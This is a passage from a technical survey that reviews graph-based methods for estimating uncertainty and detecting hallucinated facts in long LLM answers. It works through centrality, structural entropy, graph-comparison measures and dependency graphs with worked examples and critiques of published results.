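Their results on Natural Questions are mixed, though they also say they found consistent gains there. Closeness had a higher AUROC than the support count in three of six settings and a lower one in the other three, with differences between −0.8 and +1.1 points. Its AUPRC was higher in all six, by about 3 to 5 points. They warn that the automatic labels were less reliable on this dataset.

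They resampled the data many times, computed both scores on each resample and applied a Wilcoxon test to the pairs. All the tests on the two main datasets gave p-values below 0.05, but this is weak evidence because the resamples all come from the same data and are not independent observations. With enough resamples, even a small difference can look significant.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

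With five or ten responses, the support count can take only a few values, so many claims tie. AUROC gives ties half credit, so any extra information that orders tied claims correctly will raise the score.

Jiang and colleagues' SC+VC baseline partly tests this explanation. The model rates each claim on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain", and this rating is averaged with the support count. Across the twelve settings, this raised AUROC by an average of 1.4 points and AUPRC by 2.4 points, or about 38% and 26% of the gains from closeness. The results varied widely. SC+VC gained 3.5 points of AUROC for GPT-3.5 on FActScore with five responses, compared with 5.7 for closeness, but gained nothing for GPT-4 with ten responses.

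SC+VC does more than break ties, because a high rating can also lift a claim above one with more support. The average AUROC gain from closeness fell from 4.3 points with five responses to 3.0 with ten, as one would expect if ties matter, though the support count also becomes more accurate with more responses. A cleaner test would rank claims by support count and use closeness only to order tied claims.

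Differences between subjects may explain another part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues appear to compute each AUROC over the claims of all subjects together, so a score's AUROC is higher if the score is lower for subjects on which the responses barely overlap. Closeness is lower for such subjects, as the example with five responses showed.

This could also explain why eigenvector centrality did badly, even though it favours e over d more strongly than closeness does. In each graph, the squares of the eigenvector centralities add up to 1, and so do the PageRank values. Both scores therefore tend to be lower in larger graphs, which makes claims about different subjects hard to compare. Computing AUROC separately for each subject would show whether closeness is also better at finding the false claims within a single set of responses.

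Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the distances between claims in the FActScore graphs for GPT-3.5. False claims were generally farther from other claims than true ones were. But false claims also have less support, meaning that they appear in fewer responses, so they usually share a response with fewer other claims. The longer distances may therefore reflect only this lower support. Comparing true and false claims with equal support would separate the effect of distance from that of support.

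Their second ablation is better evidence that closeness uses information beyond a claim's support count. They scored the same claims each time but varied how many responses they split into claims to build the graph. Performance rose steadily with the number of responses. The extra claim nodes can't change the support counts of the scored claims, so the improvement must come from the rest of the graph.

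### Filtering an answer by claim score

Like Wang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues use claim scores to write a better answer from several responses. Their method, uncertainty-aware decoding, keeps only the claims whose uncertainty is below a threshold. They choose the threshold from a percentile of the scores on a small training set, an approach that can also provide statistical guarantees under certain conditions.

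The test used GPT-3.5 on 180 people from FActScore, with five responses for each. Factuality was the share of claims in the final text that were correct, and informativeness was the number of claims. A stricter threshold usually raises factuality and lowers informativeness. An empty answer counts as fully factual, so a fair comparison requires answers of similar length.

Filtering raised factuality by up to 18% at the length of an ordinary temperature-zero response. Most of this gain doesn't depend on closeness, because filtering by support count also worked well. Filtering by closeness gave 2–4% higher factuality than the other filtering methods. When 95% of the claims had to be correct, it kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative. Closeness also takes more distinct values than the support count, so it allows finer control over how much text to remove.

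Drawing claims from several responses, rather than just one, made longer answers more accurate but lowered the highest factuality the method could reach. With several responses, a claim missing from the main response can enter the final text, whether it is true or false.

In the Queen Suthida example, CVS Health used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write one main response and five samples, and scored the claims by degree, averaging entailment probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no answers. With a threshold of 1/3, the filter kept all 14 claims from the main response, added 7 from the samples and rejected 16. The rejected claims include her year of birth, 1978, and the exact date of her wedding, 1 May 2019, both of which are correct.

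The year of birth scored 0.166, as expected for a claim that only one of the six responses mentions. The wedding date scored 0.331. Two clear mentions in six responses should give 1/3, but the classifier's probabilities were slightly below 1, which put the claim under the threshold. A claim that the queen had a distinguished career in aviation was kept with a score of 0.794, although the only other claims about aviation in the merged list are that she worked as a flight attendant and that she worked for Thai Airways.

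### Structural entropy

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaces centrality with structural entropy, which Li and Pan introduced in 2016. This measure is based on the number of bits needed to record the position of a random walk on a graph. A graph with tightly connected groups needs fewer bits, because each node can have a short code that is valid within its group, and the group's own code is added only when the walk enters the group.

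An encoding tree represents the grouping. Its root contains all the nodes of the graph, its leaves are single nodes, and the levels between them are groups and subgroups. The structural entropy for a given tree is

H = −Σ (g_α / vol) log₂(V_α / V_α⁻), summed over all tree nodes α except the root.

For an undirected graph, V_α is the sum of the degrees of the graph nodes in α, V_α⁻ is the same sum for the parent of α, and vol is the sum for the whole graph. The term g_α is the total weight of the edges that lead out of α, so a group with few such edges adds little.

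The algorithm starts with every graph node directly under the root. At each step, it joins two tree nodes with the same parent into a new group, using the pair that lowers the entropy most. It stops when no pair would lower the entropy or the tree reaches a maximum height K.

#### Whole answers

For short answers, Zhao and colleagues build a graph of answers. The weight of the arrow from one answer to another is the probability of entailment plus half the probability of the neutral label. They divide each answer's outgoing weights by their sum to get the probabilities of a random walk. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the best tree.

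One example comparing semantic entropy with SeSE uses the question of where Albert Einstein was born. One model answers "Ulm, Germany" five times, "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" three times and "Germany" twice. Another answers Ulm five times, Bern three times and Vienna twice. Semantic entropy is almost the same for both models, at 1.39 bits for the first, whose answers are compatible, and 1.34 bits for the second, whose answers contradict each other. SeSE is 1.60 bits for the first and 2.05 bits for the second.

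However, a score based only on the weights after division by the sum can't distinguish ten identical answers from ten unrelated ones. Every arrow has a weight of 1 if the answers are identical, and 0.5 if they are unrelated and the classifier labels every pair neutral. The division changes both weights to 1/9. The printed formulas don't specify whether vol uses the weights before or after the division. The code probably uses the original weights somewhere, because the results would be hard to explain otherwise.

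Across five question sets and four models (two Llama and two Qwen), SeSE had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for KLE and 0.73 for semantic entropy. It was not the best method in every test. With the larger Qwen model on TriviaQA, for example, SeSE reached 0.79 and SelfCheckGPT reached 0.86. The best tree height was 2 on two of the question sets and 3 on the other three, so users have to choose the height for each task.

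Zhao and colleagues also prove that SeSE generalizes semantic entropy. The proof constructs a graph whose nodes are clusters and whose random walk visits each cluster with the probability that semantic entropy assigns it. It doesn't show that SeSE equals semantic entropy on the graphs that Zhao and colleagues build from answers. On such a graph with K = 1, ten identical answers have a structural entropy of 3.32 bits but a semantic entropy of 0.

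#### Single claims

For long answers, Zhao and colleagues build a claim-response graph whose claims come only from the temperature-zero response. A claim's score is the sum of the entropy terms on the path from the root of the encoding tree to that claim. They state that well-supported claims in dense parts of the graph have low scores and claims on the periphery have high ones.

The formula doesn't behave this way on the small graph from earlier. With K = 1, the scores are 0.45 for a, 0.39 for b, 0.31 for c and 0.20 for d and e, so a, the claim in all four responses, looks the most uncertain. This happens because −p log p rises with p when p is small, and each claim accounts for only a small share of the edges.

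Adding groups doesn't fix this. Putting r1, r2, c and e in one group, r3, a and b in a second, and r4 and d in a third lowers the total entropy from 3.03 to 2.22 bits. The scores become 0.51 for a and b, 0.42 for c, 0.36 for e and 0.20 for d. The code that produced the published results must differ from the printed formula, perhaps by reversing the sign.

The experiments used 7,407 claims that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash made about subjects from FActScore and PopQA. About 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. The figures in this table are AUROC scores.

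| Method | DeepSeek, FActScore | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, FActScore | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeSE | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Semantic entropy of questions about each claim | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Asking the model ten times if the claim is true | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| Support count | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.646 |

SeSE leads in every column, but the figures for the support count are lower than expected. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the support count scored between 0.735 and 0.852 on subjects from the same two sources. Newer models may make more consistent errors, which would be harder to detect by sampling. But SeSE uses the same kind of entailment judgments, so it's surprising that it does so well if the number of edges carries so little information. Publishing the edges and both methods' scores for the same claims would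 help settle this.

Zhao and colleagues report that SeSE also outperformed closeness and the other centralities. This comparison puts closeness at a disadvantage, because their graph contains claims from only one response, and Jiang and colleagues found that closeness works better with claims from more responses.

The choice of judge also matters. Conventional tools such as BERTScore and the NLI model DeBERTa did poorly at linking claims to long responses. GPT-5 was not notably better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

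Some of the false claims in the data come from the extraction step. In one example, DeepSeek correctly wrote that the Seychellois politician Danny Faure had been Minister of Finance. The extraction step changed this to Minister of Environment, and the resulting claim is labeled false. A sampling method should easily catch this error, since no other response is likely to mention that post, but it would then get credit for detecting a mistake that DeepSeek never made.

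## Comparing the graph of one answer with the graph of another

Unlike a claim-response graph, an answer graph shows when two claims are about the same person. Some methods estimate uncertainty from how much the answer graphs of the sampled responses differ.

Three invented answers to the same question illustrate what such a comparison can catch and where it goes wrong:

- A: "Ada hired Ben. Ben trained Cy."
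- B: "Ben hired Ada. Cy trained Ben."
- C: "Ben was hired by Ada. Cy learned the trade from Ben."

A and B contain exactly the same words, so counting words cannot distinguish them, but they reverse who hired whom and who trained whom. A and C are worded differently but mean nearly the same thing. A useful measure should place C close to A, and B far from both.

### Shared triples

An extractor that processes each answer separately might produce these triples:

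| Answer | First triple | Second triple |
|---|---|---|
| A | (Ada, hired, Ben) | (Ben, trained, Cy) |
| B | (Ben, hired, Ada) | (Cy, trained, Ben) |
| C | (Ada, hired, Ben) | (Cy, learned the trade from, Ben) |

The simplest comparison of two graphs G and H is the Jaccard similarity of their sets of triples, T_G and T_H:

J(G, H) = |T_G ∩ T_H| / |T_G ∪ T_H|.

A and B share none of their four triples, so their overlap is 0. The measure detects the reversal because a triple records which entity comes first. A and C hardly disagree, but they share only one of three triples, an overlap of 1/3, because the extractor reversed the entities in "was hired by" but not in "learned the trade from".

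An overlap of 1/3 is also hard to interpret. "Ada hired Ben. Ada founded the workshop" and "Ada hired Ben. Cy trained Ben" both have this overlap with A, but the first includes a different fact, while the second reverses one of A's.

The program has to detect that "learned the trade from" is the inverse of "trained" and swap the head and the tail. Giving similar relations the same name isn't enough. A program that clusters names by embedding could well merge these two, but C's second triple would then become (Cy, trained, Ben), which reverses its meaning, and C would overlap with B as much as with A.

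Another solution is to write each triple out as a sentence and compare the sentences with an NLI model. "Ben trained Cy" should then match "Cy learned the trade from Ben" but not "Cy trained Ben". If s(g, h) is the similarity of two triples, a soft version of the overlap gives each triple credit for its best match in the other graph:

S(G, H) = ½ [ (1/|T_G|) Σ_g max_h s(g, h) + (1/|T_H|) Σ_h max_g s(g, h) ].

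If the hiring triples match fully and the training triples have a similarity of 0.9, the score for A and C is 0.95. Several triples can share the same best match because, as Dong and colleagues point out, long answers may split, merge or restate each other's claims.

### A consensus graph

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, derive an uncertainty score from exact triple sets. They extract triples from 20 samples and build a consensus graph from every triple that appears in at least half of them. The distance between two graphs is the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of triples that occur in only one of the two. The uncertainty is the average distance from the consensus graph to the samples, which simplifies to

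R = Σ min(p_e, 1 − p_e), summed over all triples e,

where p_e is the share of samples that contain e. If A, B and C are the samples, only (Ada, hired, Ben) enters the consensus graph. Each of the five distinct triples adds 1/3, so R is 1.67. If the extractor writes C's second triple as (Ben, trained, Cy), the consensus graph is A and R falls to 1.33.

Here p_e is a support count based on exact matches, so comparing whole graphs reduces to summing the scores of single triples. How the triples connect does not affect the result.

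Tomov and colleagues prove that R can't exceed the samples' average distance from the correct graph. The consensus graph is the graph with the smallest average distance to the samples, so the correct graph can't be closer to them on average. A high R therefore implies large errors, but a low R doesn't imply small ones, because R is 0 whenever all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong.

They tested the method on news summaries with four language models and scored it by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. Each cell gives R's result first and then the best result among seven other uncertainty scores. Each column uses a different measure of the consensus summary's quality: Hamming distance from the reference summary's graph, F1 between the two sets of triples, or AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well one text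 supports another.

| Model | Hamming distance | F1 | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.677 / 0.222 | 0.355 / 0.388 | 0.289 / 0.240 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.581 / 0.199 | 0.258 / 0.207 | 0.398 / 0.130 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.487 / 0.299 | 0.152 / 0.252 | 0.272 / 0.153 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.667 / 0.343 | 0.260 / 0.471 | 0.251 / 0.119 |

Length probably explains part of the large lead in the first column. A summary with more triples can differ more from both the other samples and the reference, so R and the error tend to rise together. On F1, which adjusts for the number of triples, R falls behind with three of the four models. The AlignScore results are better evidence for the method, because AlignScore compares texts and doesn't count triples.

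Tomov and colleagues also describe the graphs in this experiment as undirected. If their code discards the direction of each relation, A and B are the same graph, and the method misses the error that triples should catch.

### Pairing the nodes first

Smatch, which Cai and Knight introduced in 2013 to compare AMR graphs, pairs the nodes of the two graphs before it counts. AMR needs this step because its nodes have arbitrary names, such as "p" and "p2". Smatch searches for the one-to-one pairing that makes the most triples match. If M is that number, the score is the F1

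F = 2M / (|T_G| + |T_H|).

If each entity's name counts as one triple, every graph in the example has five triples. The best pairing in each case is Ada with Ada, Ben with Ben and Cy with Cy. A and B then match on the three names but on neither relation, for a score of 0.6. A and C match on the three names and the hiring, for a score of 0.8. The names raise both scores, so two answers about the same people look fairly similar even if they agree on nothing else.

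Smatch treats labels as either equal or different, so "trained" is as far from "learned" as from "insulted". It also has to search for the best way to pair the nodes of the two graphs. Two graphs with ten nodes each have about 3.6 million complete pairings, so the usual program improves a starting guess step by step and can miss the best pairing.

Graph edit distance is the cost of the cheapest series of changes that turns one graph into the other:

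GED(G, H) = min Σ c(e_k), over all series of edits e_1, e_2, … that turn G into H.

The edits add, delete or relabel nodes and edges. If each edit counts as 1, the distance from A to B is 4, because both edges have to be deleted and added again in the opposite direction. The distance from A to C is 2. The distance grows with the size of the graphs, so comparing short answers with long ones requires dividing it by the number of nodes and edges.

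If an edit distance counts every replacement equally, replacing "1979" with "1980" adds as much distance as replacing it with "Crawley". Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, therefore embed the texts of the nodes and edges before they compute an edit distance. The graphs they compare represent explanations of answers. To produce one, the language model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, answers them, and connects the answers into a graph that runs from the original question to the conclusion, with answers as nodes and sub-questions as edges.

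Because the model builds the graph itself, no separate extractor can misread a finished text. But the graph may not match the explanation the model would have written without these prompts, so variation between graphs is only indirect evidence about ordinary explanations.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

Weisfeiler-Leman kernels avoid the search for a pairing. They start with each node's label and then repeat one step: every node gets a new label that combines its current label with those of its neighbours. After one round, a label describes a node and its neighbours, and after two rounds, it also covers the neighbours' neighbours. The kernel counts how often each label occurs in each graph, over all rounds, and multiplies the counts:

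k(G, H) = Σ_i Σ_σ c_i(G, σ) · c_i(H, σ).

Here c_i(G, σ) is the number of nodes in G with label σ after round i. Dividing k(G, H) by √(k(G, G) · k(H, H)) gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Computing the kernel takes time proportional to the number of rounds times the number of edges, according to Haskins and Adams, who use it in KEA Explain.

The definition Haskins and Adams print counts only node labels. If neighbours count in both directions, it can't distinguish any of the three answers, since each graph links Ada to Ben and Ben to Cy. It would also give the same score to "Ada hired Ben" and "Ada fired Ben". But they prepare the relation names for comparison, so their code may include them, for example by turning each relation into a node.

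Suppose the new labels also record the name and direction of each relation. All three names match at the start. After one round, no node of A matches a node of B. Ada's label is still the same in A and C, because she hired Ben in both. The similarity is therefore 3/6 (0.50) for A and B, and 4/6 (0.67) for A and C.

More rounds make the comparison stricter. The mismatch over Cy's training changes Ben's label after the first round and Ada's after the second, so no labels match from then on. With five rounds, the number Haskins and Adams use, this one differently worded relation lowers the similarity of A and C to 0.22, compared with 0.17 for A and B.

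For AMR graphs, *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO* (2021) introduces similarity measures based on the same idea, designed to be accurate and to align graphs efficiently. It also provides a benchmark for checking AMR measures against people's judgements of how similar two sentences are. A comparable benchmark for the answer graphs of long responses would show whether a graph distance reflects differences in meaning, before anyone uses it to predict errors.

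### Moving one graph onto another

Optimal transport replaces the strict pairing of nodes with a soft one. Each graph has a total weight of 1, spread over its nodes, and the method moves the weight of one graph onto the other in the way that minimizes the total mismatch. A node can split its weight among several nodes, so one long claim can align with two short ones.

Gromov-Wasserstein transport bases the cost on structure alone. Liang and Yang (2026), in *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport*, describe it as a way to align two sets of objects when only the relations within each set are comparable. The fused version also compares what the nodes mean:

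FGW = min over Π of [ (1 − α) Σ d(i, j) Π_ij + α Σ (C_ii′ − D_jj′)² Π_ij Π_i′j′ ].

Π_ij is the weight moved from node i of the first graph to node j of the second, and d(i, j) is the difference in meaning between the two nodes. C and D describe the edges of the first and second graphs, respectively. In the simplest case, C_ii′ is 1 if an arrow runs from i to i′ and 0 otherwise. The parameter α sets how much structure counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only structure counts).

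The three answers show why both terms are necessary. The arrows in A run from Ada to Ben to Cy, and those in B run from Cy to Ben to Ada. With α = 1, the method ignores the names, so it can pair Ada with Cy and Cy with Ada at a cost of 0. The cost between A and C is 0.22, because both arrows in C point to Ben. Comparing structure alone therefore makes the reversed answer identical to A and the paraphrase different from it.

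If d is 0 for equal names and 1 for different ones, pairing each person with themselves gives the smaller total at α = 0.5. That total is 0.22 for A and B, and 0.11 for A and C. Above α = 0.75, B is again closer to A than C is. Anyone who uses this distance therefore has to choose α carefully, preferably on data that they don't use for evaluation.

| Measure | Value for identical graphs | A and B | A and C | What it ignores |
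|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple overlap | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Paraphrases and partly matching triples |
| Smatch | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | How similar two different labels are |
| Graph edit distance, equal costs | 0 | 4 | 2 | How similar two different labels are |
| Weisfeiler-Leman, one round, with relations | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | How similar two different labels are |
| Fused Gromov-Wasserstein, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | The names of the relations |

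With these settings, every measure rates C closer to A than B, but none rates A and C as identical. Rewriting C's second triple as (Ben, trained, Cy) would make A and C identical under all five measures. In this example, consistent extraction matters more than the choice of measure.

The transport problem is also nonconvex, because its structural term multiplies weights together. A solver can therefore return an alignment that doesn't minimize the transport cost, and the computed cost can depend partly on the solver. Liang and Yang prove that their algorithm reaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no immediate improvement, but this needn't be the best alignment overall.

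The standard version also has to move all the weight. If one answer contains an extra fact, that fact's weight has to go to something unrelated, and the cost rises even though the answers don't conflict. Liang and Yang mention unbalanced variants that relax this requirement. These variants seem better suited to long answers, which often differ in what they include.

### GAUSS and the anchor answer

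*GAUSS*, a method presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, applies graph alignment directly to uncertainty in long answers. It turns each sampled answer into a graph of atomic facts and the relations among them. One answer serves as the anchor, and its uncertainty is the expected cost of aligning its graph with the graphs of the others. With N other samples, the natural estimate is

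U(G₀) = (1/N) Σ d(G₀, G_i),

where G₀ is the anchor's graph and d is the cost of the alignment.

The abstract is right that claim-response graphs ignore how facts within an answer depend on one another. According to the lay summary, GAUSS identified answers with factual errors better than existing methods did, across several datasets and language models. The conference's page has only these two summaries, and neither gives the cost function, datasets, competing methods or any figures. Readers therefore can't judge how large the improvement is or whether it comes from the relations among the facts. Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance would fit the description, but neither summary mentions it.

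The choice of cost function can decide the result. Suppose A, B and C are the samples and each serves as the anchor in turn. With the fused distance from the table as the cost function, the uncertainty is 0.17 for both A and B and 0.11 for C. A therefore looks no more reliable than B, even though C supports A and both other samples contradict B. The fused distance ignores the names of the relations, so it treats the second half of C as just an arrow from Cy to Ben, which B also has. With 1 − J as the distance, the uncertainty is 0.83 for A and C and 1 for B, which correctly ranks B as the least reliable.

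As defined, the expected cost is also a single number for the whole anchor answer. But an alignment shows which facts match poorly, so it should be possible to divide the cost among them. A useful test would compare the resulting scores for single facts with plain support counts.

### Checking against Wikidata

The same measures can compare an answer with a trusted source. In KEA Explain, Haskins and Adams use a graph kernel to compare an answer with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. The method has five steps:

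1. A language model extracts a graph from the answer.
2. A program links the entities to their Wikidata entries, retrieves the relations between them, and adds facts from their descriptions in Wikidata and Wikipedia.
3. For each triple in the answer, the method keeps only the most similar triple from the reference, so facts that the answer leaves out don't count against it.
4. It gives similar labels the same name and computes the Weisfeiler-Leman similarity. A score below a threshold marks the text as a hallucination.
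5. For flagged texts, it looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). It works out which edges to add and remove, and a language model turns these edits into an explanation.

In one example, the explanation shows that a text wrongly says the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, when he had broken his wrist by punching a locker. Explanations like this are probably the method's main advantage because a graph, unlike a similarity score, shows where two texts differ. In a small test on 20 summaries, the average rating was 4.85 out of 5 for the most inaccurate summaries but 3.15 for those with milder errors.

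The detection results are weak on the GPT-3 biographies from WikiBio. Haskins and Adams report a precision of 0.734, a recall of 0.984 and an F1 of 0.841, close to the 0.879 they list for SelfCheckGPT. But, as with GCA, flagging everything would score slightly higher, at about 0.844. The method's balanced accuracy is 0.523, barely better than guessing, which together with the recall implies that it left only about 6% of the accurate text unflagged.

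Haskins and Adams's method works better when the reference is a supplied document. On two sets of news summaries, it reached balanced accuracies of 0.761 and 0.711, compared with 0.792 and 0.781 for the best version of GraphEval. They tuned the threshold on each dataset (0.15 and 0.5), so their figures are probably too high.

Gaps in Wikidata are the suspected cause of many of the false alarms on WikiBio. If the database has no entry for a minor footballer's former club, a true statement about the club has nothing to match. A low kernel score therefore doesn't show whether a claim is false or Wikidata just lacks the fact.

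Comparing an answer's graph with the graphs of other samples requires no database, so it can cover subjects that no database includes, but it misses any error that all the samples share. Comparing it with a reference can reveal such an error if the reference contains the relevant fact. Even when both comparisons use the same kernel, the first estimates uncertainty and the second estimates factual error.

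### The same facts in a different arrangement

Two answers can contain the same true facts but have different graphs or present the facts in a different order. The difference should count as uncertainty only if it changes what the answers claim. "Cy was trained by Ben, whom Ada had hired" reverses the order in which A mentions the events but makes the same claims. "Ben trained Cy, and only later did Ada hire Ben" has the same two triples as A but gives a different account if A's order is meant to be chronological.

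Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, show how much the order of events can matter. In the true version of one of their examples, Mike was violent, and Amy then left him and went out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Each statement about what someone did is still true, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

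MontageLie is a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled the events to four degrees. The language model then wrote a fluent new story in which the events happened in the shuffled order. Annotators who checked a sample found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the stories at every degree of shuffling.

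FActScore, which checks each fact separately, had an AUROC of 0.50 at telling the correct summaries from the shuffled ones, no better than chance. The best existing method, a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole text, reached 0.64. Exact triple overlap would also fail to distinguish correct summaries from shuffled ones if the triples don't record when the events happened.

Zheng and colleagues propose a score, DoveScore, that treats descriptions and events differently. That octopuses have three hearts is true wherever it appears in a text, while events have an order. The score is

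DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D.

S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and α is the share of facts that are events. S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If the source states that Ada hired Ben before he trained Cy, a text that reverses the order gets 0 for order and 0 overall, even though both events are correct.

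DoveScore's average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for FActScore using the same language model. But it beat the prompt for the whole text by only about 1 point, and on the least shuffled stories it did slightly worse than the best existing method. Checking the order of events helps, but extracting that order reliably is still difficult.

An answer graph could represent the sequence with events as nodes and edges for "before" and "caused". These edges would themselves be claims, so samples that differ on them disagree in substance. If the edges only recorded sentence order, harmless differences in presentation would count as disagreement. The lay summary for GAUSS states that uncertainty rises when answers differ in meaning "or organization", but does not explain which kind of organization counts.

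Da and colleagues compare the reasoning graphs of a model's explanations and treat differences between them as uncertainty, even when the explanations reach the same conclusion. Such differences can be a sign of unstable reasoning, but a problem may also have two valid ways to solve it, and a model that uses both would look less certain than a model that always uses the same one.

MontageLie could help test a distance between answer graphs. Besides its shuffled stories, it contains paraphrases that narrate the original events in a different order, for example as a flashback, without changing what happened. A good distance should place these paraphrases close to the original and the shuffled stories far from it.

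## Claims that depend on other claims

Suppose a response says that a firm was founded in 1921 and that it turned fifty in 1971. If the founding year is wrong, the anniversary is wrong too. Support counts and centralities score the two claims separately, so a filter may delete the founding year and keep the anniversary, from which a reader can still work out the deleted year.

Treating the claims as independent also gives wrong probabilities. Suppose 12 of 20 samples make both claims and the other eight make neither, so each claim has a support count of 0.6. Multiplying the support counts gives a 36% chance that both claims are right. But the claims are true or false together, so if 0.6 is a fair estimate for one, it is also a fair estimate for the pair.

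### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph is an answer graph whose nodes are claims or reasoning steps and whose arrows run from premises to conclusions. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it depends on, directly or through other claims. The graph has no cycles because no claim can depend on itself. GAUSS also uses relations among the facts in an answer, but only to compare whole graphs.

Logic alone doesn't determine which way an arrow between two claims points, because sometimes each can be inferred from the other, as with a founding year and an anniversary. The direction depends on which claim the response uses to support the other, so a language model usually supplies it, either while writing the answer or afterwards.

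### Passing uncertainty along the arrows

Probability theory gives a simple rule for a claim c and its premises:

P(c and premises) = P(c | premises) × P(premises).

If each step of a five-step argument is right 95% of the time when the earlier steps are right, multiplying these probabilities shows that the whole argument is right only 77% of the time. This rule needs conditional probabilities, and a support count isn't one. Samples with the wrong founding year also tend to have the wrong anniversary, so the anniversary's support count already reflects doubt about the year, and multiplying the two counts includes that doubt twice. An alternative is to use the share of samples that entail both a claim and all the claims it depends on, which is 0.6 in the example of the firm. This share is too low when samples state a conclusion but leave out its premises.

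*Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), starts from the model's token probabilities instead, so it needs access to those probabilities but no repeated sampling. The method builds a graph of the entities and sentences in a passage. It spreads uncertainty between related entities, then scores each sentence using the result and the probability that the sentence contradicts its neighbours. Chen and colleagues report a 19.78% improvement in detecting hallucinated passages.

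These edges are looser than the arrows of a dependency graph. Two people in a passage may be related, but doubt about where one was born gives little reason to doubt claims about the other. A contradiction between two sentences shows that at least one is wrong but not which, so it can also raise the uncertainty of a true sentence. The graph network that Fang and colleagues use in GCA also passes information between neighbours, but this information describes the facts, not their uncertainty.

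#### A rule learned from labelled answers

Another option is to learn how uncertainty should spread. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *GENUINE*, do this with a graph of words. They parse each sentence of a response into a dependency tree, whose links are grammatical, not logical, and join the roots of the trees. Each word carries its probability and the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. With open models, it also carries the hidden state, a vector from inside the network. One round of the method computes

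Z = f(A, X; θ₁), S = softmax(f(A, X; θ₂)), X′ = SZ, A′ = SASᵀ.

X holds the features of the words, and A records which words are linked. The graph neural network f mixes each word's features with those of its neighbours. S assigns the words to groups, and X′ and A′ describe the smaller graph of groups, which is the input to the next round. Training adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ until the final output predicts whether the response is correct. The experiments used 60% of each dataset for training.

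GENUINE's AUROC was up to 29% higher than that of methods based on semantic entropy, which need no training labels. The ablation for Llama3-8B measures how much the graph contributes. "Fusion" combines the groups learned from probabilities with those learned from hidden states. WMT is a translation benchmark.

| Version | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, WMT |
|---|---|---|
| No graph, no fusion | 0.789 | 0.709 |
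| Graph, no fusion | 0.809 | 0.713 |
| Graph and fusion | 0.894 | 0.826 |

Most of the gain comes from fusion. Replacing the trees with links between adjacent words lowers the score only from 0.894 to 0.885, a small drop given that runs vary by about 0.03. The drop was larger for Gemma2-9B, from 0.905 to 0.846. Fusion may not be essential either, since a version with trees but no hidden states scored 0.903 for Llama3-8B.

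The method is also sensitive to wrong training labels. Corrupting 1% of them lowered AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.894 to 0.821, and corrupting 2% lowered it to 0.705. Automatic correctness labels rarely have error rates that low. Wang and colleagues describe the version without hidden states as suitable for black-box models, but it still needs token probabilities.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

Premises matter most when a model reasons step by step. Da and colleagues compare the reasoning graphs of several explanations. Their method needs only a few worked examples in the prompt, not training. It separately measures how many steps are redundant, but it doesn't pass uncertainty along the graphs' arrows.

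*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) builds on this idea. Its framework, GRAPHEVAL, is unrelated to the triple-based GraphEval. For each question, the model writes 20 reasoning chains of three to six steps at a temperature of 0.7, and marks which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o then splits the steps into atomic facts without changing the marked dependencies.

An arrow shows that the model used a premise to reach a conclusion, but the conclusion may not follow from it. The example in the extraction prompt illustrates this by accident. The inside of a matchbox is given as 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 inches and a nickel as 0.835 inches across and 0.077 inches thick, with the conclusion that the nickel fits. The arrows are right, but the conclusion is false because the nickel is too wide to lie flat and slightly too big to fit even when tilted.

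#### Scoring agreement between chains

To compare two chains, the method pairs their facts and their arrows by embedding. A pair costs 1 minus its cosine similarity, and each unpaired item costs 1. Dividing the total by the average number of facts gives the normalized edit distance, nGED. The distance between the chains is

d = 1 − [0.4 S_end + 0.6 exp(−5 nGED²)],

where S_end is the cosine similarity of their final facts. Suppose two chains each have six facts and six arrows, reach the same conclusion, and have an average cost of 0.2 per pair. Then nGED is 2.4/6 = 0.4 and d is 0.33. Facts and arrows are paired separately, so nothing forces two paired arrows to connect matching facts.

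The Graph Reasoning Coherence Score, GRCS, is 1/(1 + the mean of d over all pairs of chains). It is 1 if all the chains are identical and falls towards 0.5 as they diverge. Revalor and colleagues test it against faithfulness, which is whether the model relies on its stated reasoning. They give the model increasingly long parts of a chain, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the model reaches its answer before it gets the whole chain.

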